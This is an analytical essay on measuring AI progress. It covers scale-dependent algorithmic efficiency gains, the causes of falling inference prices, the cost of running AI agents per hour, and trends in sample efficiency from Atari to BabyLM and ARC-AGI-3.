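The gain from a second invention, Chinchilla scaling, also depends on scale. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to heavily favour larger models over more training data as compute budgets grew. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate, which became known as Chinchilla scaling. Developers who followed the older advice would have lost little efficiency in small training runs, but more as the runs got larger.

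For a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the paper's compute budget for 2023, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 352× efficiency gain to the move from LSTMs to early Transformers, 3.7× to Chinchilla scaling, and 2.6× to improvements that work equally well at all scales. Together these give a gain of roughly 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. The first two, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total, measured in orders of magnitude. At 10^16 operations, the total gain over the same years might be only about 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law would give in ten years.

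The total is very uncertain. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the team extrapolated its curves across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals from 485× to 35,860×. An earlier version of the paper gave 6,930×, a figure that Tadepalli still uses. LSTMs might also scale better if researchers tuned them as carefully as they have tuned Transformers. The claim that most of the gain depends on scale is more robust because it held under all of the team's changes to the exponents, but it covers inventions only up to 2023.

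When an algorithm's efficiency multiplier depends on scale, a yearly rate of algorithmic progress means little unless the baseline method is stated. Suppose a series of ever larger Transformers all use the same design, which is twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer. Their algorithmic advantage has two correct growth rates: about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, and zero relative to ordinary Transformers, where the advantage stays at 2×.

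### Compute and time rise together

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, used this result to dispute the eight-month halving time in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026). He supposes that developers switch to Transformers in 2018 and then build bigger ones until 2025 without improving any algorithm. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times as large at the 2025 scale as at the 2018 scale, he argues, the method of the 2024 estimate would still record another tenfold gain in algorithms.

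One reader doubted that the method would make this mistake, because the data include many models from after 2018, of different ages and sizes. If an old and a new model with the same compute perform equally well, a regression should show no progress between them. But the reader conceded that compute and time are so strongly correlated in the data that the results are extremely noisy.

The difficulty is easy to see in the formula. Taking logarithms gives

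ln(L − E) = ln A − α ln C − αgt.

If every developer's compute grows at the same steady rate c, then ln C equals a constant plus ct, and the right-hand side becomes a constant minus α(c + g)t. The data then determine only the product α(c + g), so many pairs of α and g fit equally well.

For example, suppose the removable loss falls by 20% a year while compute grows 4× a year, which is close to the real growth for notable models. Three different values of α fit these figures equally well but imply different rates of algorithmic progress. If α is 0.09, effective compute grows about 12× a year, so algorithms contribute 3×. If α is 0.12, effective compute grows 6.4× and algorithms contribute 1.6×. If α is 0.16, compute accounts for the whole fall in loss and algorithms have not improved.

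Real data are better than this because some models are off the trend, such as a small model from a late year or an unusually large one from an early year, and these help separate the two effects. But such models are scarce, and their developers may be unusual in other ways too. Gundlach and colleagues cite Parker Whitfill's argument that measured efficiency is itself correlated with compute in such data, and that correcting for this might lower the estimated progress by about an order of magnitude.

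A direct comparison of old and new methods at the same sizes avoids the problem. This is easy to run at 10^16 operations, but nobody is likely to train an LSTM at frontier scale. So estimates for the largest runs, where the answer matters most, still depend on either a noisy regression or a long extrapolation.

### What belongs under "algorithms"

Byrnes thinks that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, changes to the core learning method have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or less than about 30% a year. He classes the rest of the field's work as techniques for handling long documents, tuning for particular hardware, better data, and changes such as post-training that he does not count as efficiency. He notes that he had no experience training language models, and he wrote the piece quickly.

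Besides the 2024 estimate, Byrnes mainly disputed a guess by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that better methods gave a gain of about 4× a year in 2025. Over seven years, 4× a year would compound to about 16,000×, which Byrnes finds absurd. He suspects that some gains were counted twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and problems connecting them cut the share of their capacity that it uses from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then restore the share to 60%. If the company records a 1.5× algorithmic gain and also counts the full capacity of the new chips, it has counted the same improvement twice. This could well happen, but Byrnes has no direct evidence that it explains Amodei's number. Readers also pointed out that Amodei gave 4× as the current rate and did not claim it for the previous seven years.

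Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small language model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat cost $73 seven years later. He suggests that the 600-fold saving might come from 6× cheaper hardware, 5× better learning algorithms, 2.5× better tuning and 8× better data. He guessed the individual factors to fit the total, so they show little more than that his account is possible. They also illustrate how a steep fall in cost could include only a modest gain in algorithms in the narrow sense.

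Other readers objected to leaving post-training out. A small model with good post-training can match a much larger model that has only had pre-training, so post-training saves compute, as a better optimiser does. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would, although it also made inference much more expensive. Byrnes replied that the 2024 estimate measured text prediction, which post-training does not improve, so these gains can't explain the halving time in that estimate. He seems right about that, but the readers have the stronger argument when it comes to forecasting what AI systems will be able to do, because post-training accounts for much of the recent improvement.

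Post-training counts as an efficiency gain only if enough extra pre-training would have achieved the same result. One reader claimed that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers, had let models do advanced mathematics and programming for the first time. If a larger model of the old kind could never have done this, no amount of compute can substitute for the new method, and f(C) is undefined.

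Data is the most contested category. A reader of Byrnes's essay compared DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, with two families of models from 2023. Gopher matched their scores on one benchmark with about a tenth of the compute, which the reader offered as evidence of hidden algorithmic skill. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data included about twenty times as much text from books. Nobody outside DeepMind can easily tell which explanation is right, and most comparisons between companies have the same problem. According to Gundlach and colleagues, most older web data sets are within a factor of 3 of one another in training efficiency, while one newer set's creators claim a tenfold gain.

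Whether to call such gains algorithmic depends on where the data came from. A company that pays experts to write solutions to hard problems is buying an input, much as it buys chips, and a better training method might not replace it. Synthetic data, which an existing model generates, looks more like a product of better methods. Some readers argued for classing it that way because AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned from games it played against itself. But generating data takes compute. If a developer uses a large model to produce millions of worked examples for a small one, the small model's training run looks very efficient partly because its total leaves out the compute used to produce the examples. Some of the algorithmic gain in the MIRI researcher's estimate of 16× to 60× therefore comes from compute that the estimate does not count.

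### How far one replaces the other

Algorithms and compute can substitute for each other, but how much compute a better algorithm saves depends on the size of the training run and on whether someone has already reached the target. The savings are largest when developers repeat a known result, because they can learn from the leaders' outputs and avoid their mistakes. For pre-training at the frontier, a reasonable estimate is that algorithms improved efficiency by 2× to 3× a year from 2012 to 2023, though the true rate could be well above or below that range. A developer limited to small runs would have gained perhaps 30% a year over the same period.

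Poorer developers also get less from the best methods than richer ones do, because the gains grow with scale. The gap in effective compute is therefore wider than the gap in chips.

One of Tadepalli's four estimates of the underlying rate of progress counts only the part that does not depend on scale, which is 2.6× over eleven years, or about 9% a year. If compute stopped growing for everyone, progress would be faster than that, because developers could still do training runs as large as before and get the full benefit of any new invention that works best at that size. But old inventions would no longer become more valuable as runs grew, an effect that seems to have supplied a large part of the measured trend. Developers might also miss some new inventions, because a method that helps only in large runs can look useless in a small test.

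A chip shortage would therefore probably slow the measured progress of algorithms as well as the growth of compute. Forecasters who expect algorithms to keep improving at the usual pace and make up for the lost compute growth are relying on a rate measured while compute was growing about fourfold every year.

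## Does cheaper inference have the same causes as better training?

The price of a million tokens from a model at the level of GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 in November 2022 to $0.07 by October 2024, according to Stanford figures in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes.

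The 0.4% forecast has one step for finding the algorithms and another for running them cheaply. If better training methods caused most of the fall in inference prices, progress on the first step mostly brings progress on the second. If the savings came from better chips, more efficient ways of serving customers or lower profits, running costs could keep falling even if training methods did not improve.

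### Where the savings come from

To produce a token, chips perform about two operations for each parameter that the model uses. The price of a task is therefore roughly

price = tokens × operations per token ÷ operations per dollar × markup.

Better training can reduce the number of tokens a model uses and the operations per token. Operations per dollar depend on the chips and how busy their owner keeps them, and the provider's markup depends mostly on competition.

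| Source of the saving | How it works | Is it also training progress? |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models, trained better | A model with fewer parameters reaches the same score | Yes |
| Distillation | A small model learns from a large model's outputs | Yes, but someone must train the large model first |
| Sparse architectures | Each token passes through only part of the network | Yes, because training needs fewer operations too |
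| Shorter reasoning | Post-training teaches a model to answer in fewer tokens | Yes |
| Lower precision | Chips store and multiply numbers with fewer digits | Partly: it can speed up training, but engineers can also apply it to a finished model |
| Batching | A chip reads the parameters once and uses them for many customers | No |
| Speculative decoding | A small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together | No |
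| Better chips | A dollar buys more operations | No, but they make training cheaper too |
| Thinner margins | The seller charges less above cost | No |

Batching helps because reading parameters from memory often takes a chip longer than calculating with them, so a chip that serves one customer at a time spends most of its time waiting for memory. Speculative decoding similarly helps because a large model can check five drafted tokens in little more time than it needs to write one. Neither technique improves the model or makes it cheaper to train.

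Smaller models are the closest link between training and inference, but they reduce inference cost by a smaller factor than training compute. Under Chinchilla scaling, developers increase model size and training data at the same rate, so training compute grows as the square of model size. If a new method cuts the training compute for a given score by a factor of g, model size and cost per token can both fall by a factor of √g. A threefold yearly gain in training efficiency would therefore make inference only about 1.7 times cheaper each year. Any faster fall must come from other rows of the table, or from developers who train small models on far more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

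### The price of a fixed score

Hans Gundlach, who led the invention-by-invention study of training efficiency, also worked on the best attempt to separate these causes. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) measured the cost of running a whole benchmark. The researchers took the lowest available token prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from archived web pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model used on three tests: GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest, and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software).

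For each test, they fitted

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t,

where t is time in years and logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. β₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of the price at a constant score. The main regressions cover only models on the price-performance frontier, meaning that no earlier model had both a better score and a lower price.

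Prices fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7 a year on the mathematics test (5.3 to 25.9). On SWE-bench Verified the central estimate was 4.7, but with only 13 data points the interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the data are compatible with no fall.

To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues repeated the analysis with open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these, so no seller can charge much more than the cost of the computing. Their prices fell by 4.6× a year on the science questions and 4.7× on mathematics. The team divided these rates by about 1.4 to account for cheaper hardware, which left 3.2× and 3.3×. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, more recently estimated that chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, which would barely change the result.

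The remaining 3× is less certain than the agreement between the two tests suggests. When the team included every open-weight model, not just those on the frontier, the price for a given science score fell by only 1.2× a year, less than cheaper hardware alone should have achieved. The team attributes this to many developers optimising for other things, such as speed. The 3× is therefore the gain for a customer who always chooses the best-value model.

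It also combines several causes, since the team counts distillation, better data and sparse architectures as algorithmic progress. If pre-training efficiency improves by 2× to 3× a year, as it seems to have done up to 2023, the square-root rule gives 1.4× to 1.7× a year for inference. That is a third to a half of the 3× on a logarithmic scale. The rest must come from the other training methods in the table and from better serving. This calculation is rough and uses rates from different years, but it suggests that much of the progress in training and inference has the same causes, and that neither rate can be used in place of the other.

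Even a single price cut can be hard to explain. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest current model, by 80% and that of the mid-range Terra by 20%. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) credited greater efficiency, while Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) noted that cheap Chinese open-weight models had been putting pressure on the company. A general improvement in serving should help both models by similar amounts, so the difference between the two cuts suggests that pricing strategy played some part. OpenAI also said, in an account quoted by Willison (2026), that engineers used the strongest GPT-5.6 model to find wasted work in the calculations that produce each token. AI assistance is therefore a possible common cause of cheaper inference and better training, though a seller's own account is weak evidence of how much it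 contributed.

### Why the estimates disagree

Other studies put the yearly fall in price anywhere from less than 2× to 900×.

| Estimate | What the price covers | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, per token | Cheapest token from a model above a set score | 9× to 900× |
| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a set score, counting tokens used | 13× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a benchmark at a set score | 5× to 10× |
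| Zhu | Tokens from all models on sale, adjusted for quality | 1.7× (1.4× to 2.4×) |

Epoch AI's per-token study looked at six benchmarks and found that the price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40× a year. But price per token is a poor guide to the price of an answer when models write different amounts. If a new model costs half as much per token but writes ten times as many tokens, each answer costs five times as much. The study also started in an earlier period, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and used far fewer models per benchmark than Gundlach and colleagues did. Epoch AI conceded in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that its per-token figures were not ideal evidence, because they ignored reasoning models and were vulnerable to developers training for the tests.

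In *The Plunging Price of Thought* (September 2026), Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI corrected for token use. They found that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*. OpenAI's o3 reached one level on GPQA Diamond for $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same level for $0.0004 a question.

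The fall in prices slowed from 66% a quarter just after a model first reached a given level of performance to 32% a quarter two years later, or from about 75× to 5× a year. Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge extra until competitors arrive, but they did not test this explanation. If it is right, some of the early fall reflects shrinking profits, as Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* points out, and production costs fall more slowly than prices.

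*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives the lowest estimate, using a different kind of measurement. It combines 64 benchmarks into a single capability score and estimates how the price of a token would have changed if capability had stayed constant. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell by about 40% a year, a factor of 1.7. Sellers cut the prices of existing models by only 7% a year. Almost all of the improvement came from new, more capable models sold at about the price of the models they surpassed.

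Zhu's figure differs from those in the other studies partly because it describes the whole market, while a customer who always switches to the best bargain sees prices fall faster. However, the price of the cheapest token from any model above the January 2025 median capability also fell by only about 1.6× a year, so including expensive models can't be the whole explanation. A score based on 64 benchmarks may be harder to raise by training for particular tests. But Zhu's window is short. Two months account for half of the fall, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026.

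It's unclear from Zhu's data whether the price per completed task is rising or falling. The logarithm of the index rises by 0.31 a year in one version, rises by 0.79 in another and falls by 0.48 in a third, and all the intervals include zero. Zhu had only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and applied it to earlier months. In November, Zhu withdrew a per-task result that had appeared in the August version of the paper. The new analysis doesn't contradict Emberson and Roodman, because it covers only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in their analysis.

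### The best models cost more to run

The best available score has become more expensive even as the price of any fixed score has fallen. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark on the record-holding model rose between 3× and 18× each year. This can happen because customers buy more inference as it gets cheaper. If the price of a given amount of inference falls tenfold, but the next improvement requires a hundred times as much inference, the best result costs ten times more. These growth rates are based on only five to seven record-holders per test, so the range is more informative than either end.

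The share of the improvement that came from this extra spending varies by test. On GPQA Diamond, scores of the best-value models rose about half as fast once the team held the cost of the run constant. Holding cost constant made much less difference on the mathematics and software tests. For those skills, better training seems to have raised scores with much less extra spending per answer.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the growing cost will limit what AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, can do. He writes that over seven years, the number of parameters in leading models grew 4,000-fold and the number of tokens they generate per task grew about 100,000-fold. A Stanford study reported by Quartz found that coding agents used 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary code reasoning and chat did.

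Ord argues that reinforcement learning mainly helps by letting models make productive use of longer outputs, which someone has to pay for on every task, so he expects inference costs to remain a burden. Epoch AI accepts much of this but disputes that the burden will last. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more each, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months, or roughly 5× a year.

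The two arguments are about different costs. A company that wants last year's abilities can expect to pay less, while one that always wants the newest abilities may pay more every year. Epoch AI also gives reasons the fall in prices could slow. A model with too few parameters may never have strong general abilities, however well a developer distils it, and heavily distilled models seem more brittle than you would expect from their test scores.

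### Spending on training or on inference

A developer can often reach the same score by training a model more or by letting it generate more text before answering. OpenAI's announcement of o1, its first reasoning model, included charts of both effects on AIME problems. According to Epoch AI, Ord read the charts as showing that 100 times more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning therefore raised the score about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference, so matching 100 times more inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

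Let r be the multiple by which a developer increases reinforcement learning and s the multiple for inference. If the two effects add up, the developer gets the full improvement whenever

s × √r = 100.

Now suppose that reinforcement learning cost $100,000 to begin with, that each task cost one cent, and that customers will bring 200 million tasks.

| Plan | Training | Inference per task | Total |
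|---|---|---|---|
| 100× inference | $100,000 | $1.00 | $200 million |
| 10,000× training | $1 billion | $0.01 | $1,002 million |
| 100× training and 10× inference | $10 million | $0.10 | $30 million |

The mixed plan is the cheapest under these assumptions. If customers brought eight times as many tasks, the best plan would use half as much inference per task and four times as much training. A popular model can therefore become cheaper to run without any new discovery, because its developer has enough customers to justify more training. Someone who tracked only the price per task would mistake this substitution within a single budget for progress.

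The exchange rate is very uncertain. OpenAI's charts had no numbers on the compute axis, and Epoch AI cites a newer training method whose scores rose more than twice as steeply with compute, although at a much smaller scale. If reinforcement learning worked twice as well as in the example, the cheapest plan would cost about $9 million, with half spent on each. The trade also has limits, because reinforcement learning has let models do some tasks that they previously could not do with any amount of inference. These tasks need both, so the developer has to pay for the training and the customer for the long outputs that make use of it.

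### The $25-an-hour step

This step depends on Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate that the human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and a typical synapse receives a signal about once a second, so their estimate works out to about a million operations per signal. That may be right if thought depends on complicated chemistry inside each synapse, but it is far too high if a synapse mostly passes on a weighted signal, as a parameter does in an artificial network.

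Other estimates are much lower. Joe Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, thought that 10^15 operations per second would more likely than not be enough, given the right software. He put the chance of needing more than 10^21 at under 10%. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had started from 10^15 instead of 10^21 and kept everything else, 2023 chips would have met the price in six of their ten bands for the compute an AGI needs. The probability of this step would rise from 16% to about 76%, and the probability of the whole forecast from 0.4% to about 1.9%.

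The price studies partly support Christiano's objection that this step overlaps with the algorithms step, because new abilities have quickly become cheap. Suppose the first human-level system costs $250,000 an hour, the low end of the paper's estimate for a brain's worth of calculation. The price must fall 10,000-fold to reach $25, which takes four years at 10× a year and just under six at 5×. At either rate, a system that arrived by the mid-2030s would easily meet the 2043 deadline. At Zhu's central rate the fall takes 18 years, and the same system would miss it. The conditional probability for this step therefore depends on when the algorithms arrive and which price index's rate of decline continues.

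Current systems cost far less than $25 an hour. *WorkFactory* (2026), which includes a method for costing professional tasks done by AI agents, lists October 2026 prices for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max: $2 per million tokens of new input, $6 for output, and $0.25 for input stored from earlier steps. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second and takes 100 steps an hour, reading 100,000 stored tokens and 2,000 new ones at each step, would cost about $4 an hour, made up of $1.10 for output, $2.50 for stored input and $0.40 for new input.

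If chips have improved by 49% a year since 2023, $4 an hour buys about 5 × 10^15 operations per second. Unless Alibaba is selling below cost, the agent needs at most that much, or about a twenty-thousandth of the paper's figure for a brain. Estimates of total capacity lead to a similar conclusion without relying on prices. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that the memory in chips shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents running on frontier models at once. If each agent needed 10^20 operations per second, even 33 million would require around three trillion of the leading chips of 2023.

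An agent is still not equivalent to a person who earns $25 an hour. Benchmark tasks come with complete instructions and a way to mark the answer, and they leave out the months an employee spends learning how a workplace operates. The $25 also has to cover a share of training and, for physical work, a robot. An agent also has no price for work that no current model can do, however many tokens it uses.

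Failures and checking can also cost more than the inference. If an attempt costs c, checking it costs v, and a fraction p of attempts succeed, the average cost of a success is (c + v) / p. Suppose an agent attempts an hour's work for $2, succeeds half the time, and needs ten minutes of checking by someone who earns $60 an hour. Each success then costs $24 on average. Making inference ten times cheaper lowers that only to $20.40, while better training that raises the success rate to 90% lowers it to about $13 at the old inference price.

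## Are AI systems learning from less experience?

A new employee usually gets better at a job within weeks, after a few dozen corrections. Cheap tokens don't give an AI agent that ability. The 0.4% forecast put only a 40% chance on finding a way for AGIs to learn faster than people, assuming researchers had found the algorithms for AGI. "Faster" can refer to four quantities, and AI systems do very well on some and badly on others.

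### Samples, compute, calendar time and learning on the job

To reach a given level of skill, a system needs samples (games, sentences or attempts), compute to learn from them, and calendar time. After deployment, it can also learn from the instructions and feedback it receives.

Suppose that many copies of a system attempt a task at once, and the developer then updates all of them with the results. If training takes R such rounds with n copies, and an attempt and its feedback take time d, then

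samples = R × n

calendar time = R × d.

Extra copies shorten the calendar time only if they reduce the number of rounds. Compute depends on the number of samples and how much calculation the developer uses for each.

Starting from only the rules, AlphaGo Zero took three days to become better at Go than any human. In that time it played about 4.9 million games against itself, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. The program learned very fast in calendar time but learned very little from each game.

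Language models show a similar pattern. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites estimates that children process grammar much as adults do by age five, after hearing about 50 million words. Developers train current models on trillions of words, and each trillion is 20,000 times what the child has heard, but the training takes only months. The comparison is a little unfair to the models because they also learn law, chemistry and programming from that text.

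### Video games, 2015 to 2020

*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) defines sample efficiency as 1/S, where S is the number of samples an algorithm needs to reach a fixed score. Dorner took S from training curves in published papers, for 57 Atari video games and for simulated bodies learning to move. On Atari, sample efficiency doubled every 10 to 18 months, depending on the target score. For simulated bodies, it doubled every 5 to 24 months when the program received their exact positions, and every 4 to 9 months when it worked from images.

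The Atari gain is 1.6× to 2.3× a year, close to the usual estimates for training efficiency. But developers were also using far more samples. The most ambitious projects went from 200 million frames per game in 2015 to 90 billion, or from about 39 days of play to almost 48 years at 60 frames a second. (The paper gives the first figure as 38.6 hours, which must be an error for days.) Training still took less calendar time. DeepMind's DQN took 9.5 days to process 200 million frames in 2015, while its successor MuZero processed 20 billion in 12 hours in 2019.

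Dorner found that the best score doubled about every 12 months when developers could use as many frames as they liked, and every 23 months among programs limited to 200 million frames. He concluded that roughly half of the progress came from using more samples, and the rest from better algorithms and more compute.

A program can use extra compute to learn from the same frame several times, so it needs fewer samples. Researchers made Rainbow, a 2017 program, more than ten times as sample-efficient early in training, mainly by updating it more often for each frame it collected. One version used 32 times as much compute per frame. The basic method was already two years old, so some of the measured trend reflects new attention to sample efficiency rather than new ideas.

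None of these trends can continue indefinitely. On one simulated walking task, extending the trend implied that a program would learn to walk from a single sample within six and a half years, which Dorner thought almost certainly impossible. He left out real robots and the samples researchers use while developing a method.

### A child's share of words

The best-known test of sample efficiency for language is the BabyLM Challenge, a contest that began in 2023. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, about what a person might encounter in their first 13 years, according to The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*. A smaller track allows 10 million words.

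A limit on the amount of training text doesn't limit how many times a model can train on it. In the 2024 contest, models that made more passes over their text tended to do better, which favoured teams with more computers. The organisers responded with a second limit, described in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025). This limit caps the total number of words a model processes in training, counting repeats, at one billion in the larger track and 100 million in the smaller. The 2026 contest kept both limits (*Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, 2026).

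The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. Individual people score just under 90%. Among the models Bazin and colleagues compare, the best score after training on 10 million words rose from 73% in a 2021 paper to 80% in 2023 and 81% in 2024. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, reached 86% with 100 million words.

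Better design clearly reduces the data a model needs. On this test, GPT-BERT did better with 10 million words than the older GPT-2 design did with 100 million (75%), a saving of more than ten times. Part of the reason is that GPT-BERT also learns to fill gaps using the words on both sides, while GPT-2 uses only the words that come before.

Recent progress has been slower. In 2025 the organisers retrained GPT-BERT under the new limit on repetition, and it beat every new entry in the 100-million-word track, averaging 63.0 on the language tasks against 58.4 for the best new entry. In the smaller track, a new entry won by one point. More compute did not reliably raise scores in either track. Only four participants entered the larger track, so the result may reflect a shortage of attempts as much as a hard limit on progress.

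The models are also further from children's grasp of language than their BLiMP scores suggest. On a test of the rarer constructions that linguists argue about, GPT-2 trained on 10 million words got 65%. It was barely better than chance at forming questions, and training on 50 million words did not help. The small dataset that GPT-BERT won with also included text from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a much larger language model that was trained on vastly more words.

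### The same text, with far more compute

BabyLM's limit on repetition rules out saving data by using much more compute on each word. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied this approach in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They note that text on the web grows by only about 3% a year, far more slowly than the compute developers use for pre-training. They gave their models only 200 million tokens of web text and placed no limit on compute.

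The usual approach of making more passes or adding parameters lowered the loss on new text for a while, but the loss then rose because the models were memorising the training text. The team therefore increased weight decay, a setting that pulls the parameters towards zero, to as much as 30 times its usual value. Performance then kept improving as models got larger. Next, the team trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Such a group, called an ensemble, helps because each model learns somewhat different patterns from the same text.

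They measured the saving by estimating how much text the usual approach would need to reach the same loss. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) used a similar measure in an open contest with 100 million tokens and no limit on compute.

| Method | Training text | Saving in data |
|---|---|---|
| One model of 1.4 billion parameters, strong weight decay | 200 million tokens | 2.1× |
| Ensemble of five such models | 200 million tokens | 3.75× |
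| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size (extrapolated) | 200 million tokens | 5.2× |
| Q Labs: ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total | 100 million tokens | 10× |

A later method under the contest's rules reached 12.9×.

These savings use an enormous amount of compute. A model of 1.4 billion parameters is 140 times as large as Chinchilla scaling recommends for 200 million tokens. If each of five models trains on the text 16 times, as the team's tuning rule implies, the ensemble needs 140 × 16 × 5, or about 11,000 times the compute of one Chinchilla-style run on the same text. This ratio overstates the extra compute behind the 3.75× saving, because the approach it was compared with also repeated the text and used oversized models. Still, training this way makes sense only when collecting four times as much text is impractical.

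Kim and colleagues distilled an ensemble of eight models into a single small one that kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. With distillation, almost all the extra compute can be used in training rather than in running the model.

They also tested the approach on mathematics, starting from a three-billion-parameter Llama model. An ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text averaged 40.6% on three tests, against 39.2% for a model trained in the ordinary way on 73 billion. The team calls this a 17.5-fold saving in data. But changing one training setting, the batch size, had already raised the ordinary 4-billion-token model from 30.6% to 34.5%, so the original settings were a weak comparison. The Llama model had also been trained on a huge amount of general text before the experiment began.

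It's uncertain whether any of this would work for a frontier model. The saving appears roughly constant across the team's measurements, from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, but applying it to trillions of tokens means extrapolating by another factor of a thousand.

### Practice with a right answer

Reinforcement learning uses samples in a different way. In pre-training, a model gets feedback on every token. In reinforcement learning, it may write thousands of tokens and then receive one mark, right or wrong. If the model succeeds with probability p, that mark carries on average

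H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is one bit when the model succeeds half the time, but only about 0.011 bits when it succeeds once in a thousand attempts. So reinforcement learning needs far fewer attempts when earlier training has already made the model fairly good at the task.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published unusually detailed figures for R1-Zero, a reasoning model that it trained in this way. In each of 10,400 training steps, the model attempted 32 questions 16 times each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. Its accuracy on a mathematics contest rose from about 16% to 78%. By comparison, a student who attempted 20 problems every day for ten years would make 73,000 attempts. The model could make so many more because a program can check a numerical answer instantly, which isn't possible with something like a business plan.

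### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

After deployment, a language model usually learns without changing its parameters, using the instructions, examples and results in its input. This can take very few samples, but it seems to depend on a lot of earlier training text. The BabyLM organisers wanted to test models by showing them a few examples in a prompt, but dropped the plan because models trained on so little text could not reliably learn from the examples. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the internal mechanism for this kind of learning forms only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training.

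ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests this ability directly. Each environment is a small game with several levels and no instructions. The player has to work out the controls, the rules and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the environments.

The score depends on how many actions a system uses as well as on whether it finishes. Under the scoring rule at launch, a completed level earned

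(human actions / system's actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1, and an unfinished level earned nothing. If the human reference is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Trying every button until something works is therefore close to worthless.

The best model at the March release scored 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The foundation uses the Standard harness to compare companies on equal terms. Under the launch scoring rule, a system that finished every level would score 0.50% if it used 14 times as many actions as the human reference, and 62.7% if it used 1.3 times as many. The actual 0.50% probably came mostly from unfinished levels. Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which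 used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory.

This is the best evidence that AI systems have begun to learn from little experience, and the rise took only six months. However, it is evidence about learning after deployment. The score doesn't count the text and practice used to train the model, some of which may have resembled these games, or the computation between moves. A model can therefore score higher by thinking for longer before each action, using more compute in place of samples.

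The games also give unusually good feedback. Each action has an immediate, visible result, nothing breaks, and there is no sensor noise. A high score therefore shows little about how well a system would learn to handle a slippery object, and even less about how well it would learn to run a farm, where a mistake made in March may not become apparent until September.

### Ten thousand copies

In the debate over the 40% step, Christiano argued that the calendar time needed for learning was hardly an obstacle. People learn most physical skills within ten years, and an AI system could learn alongside thousands of copies of itself. He thought that 10,000 copies would very likely cut the time at least tenfold. Existing methods seemed to need about 10,000 attempts in sequence, with the rest run in parallel. At an hour per attempt, the sequence would take about 14 months. Two years later, R1-Zero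 was trained for 10,400 steps, close to his figure of 10,000 sequential attempts.

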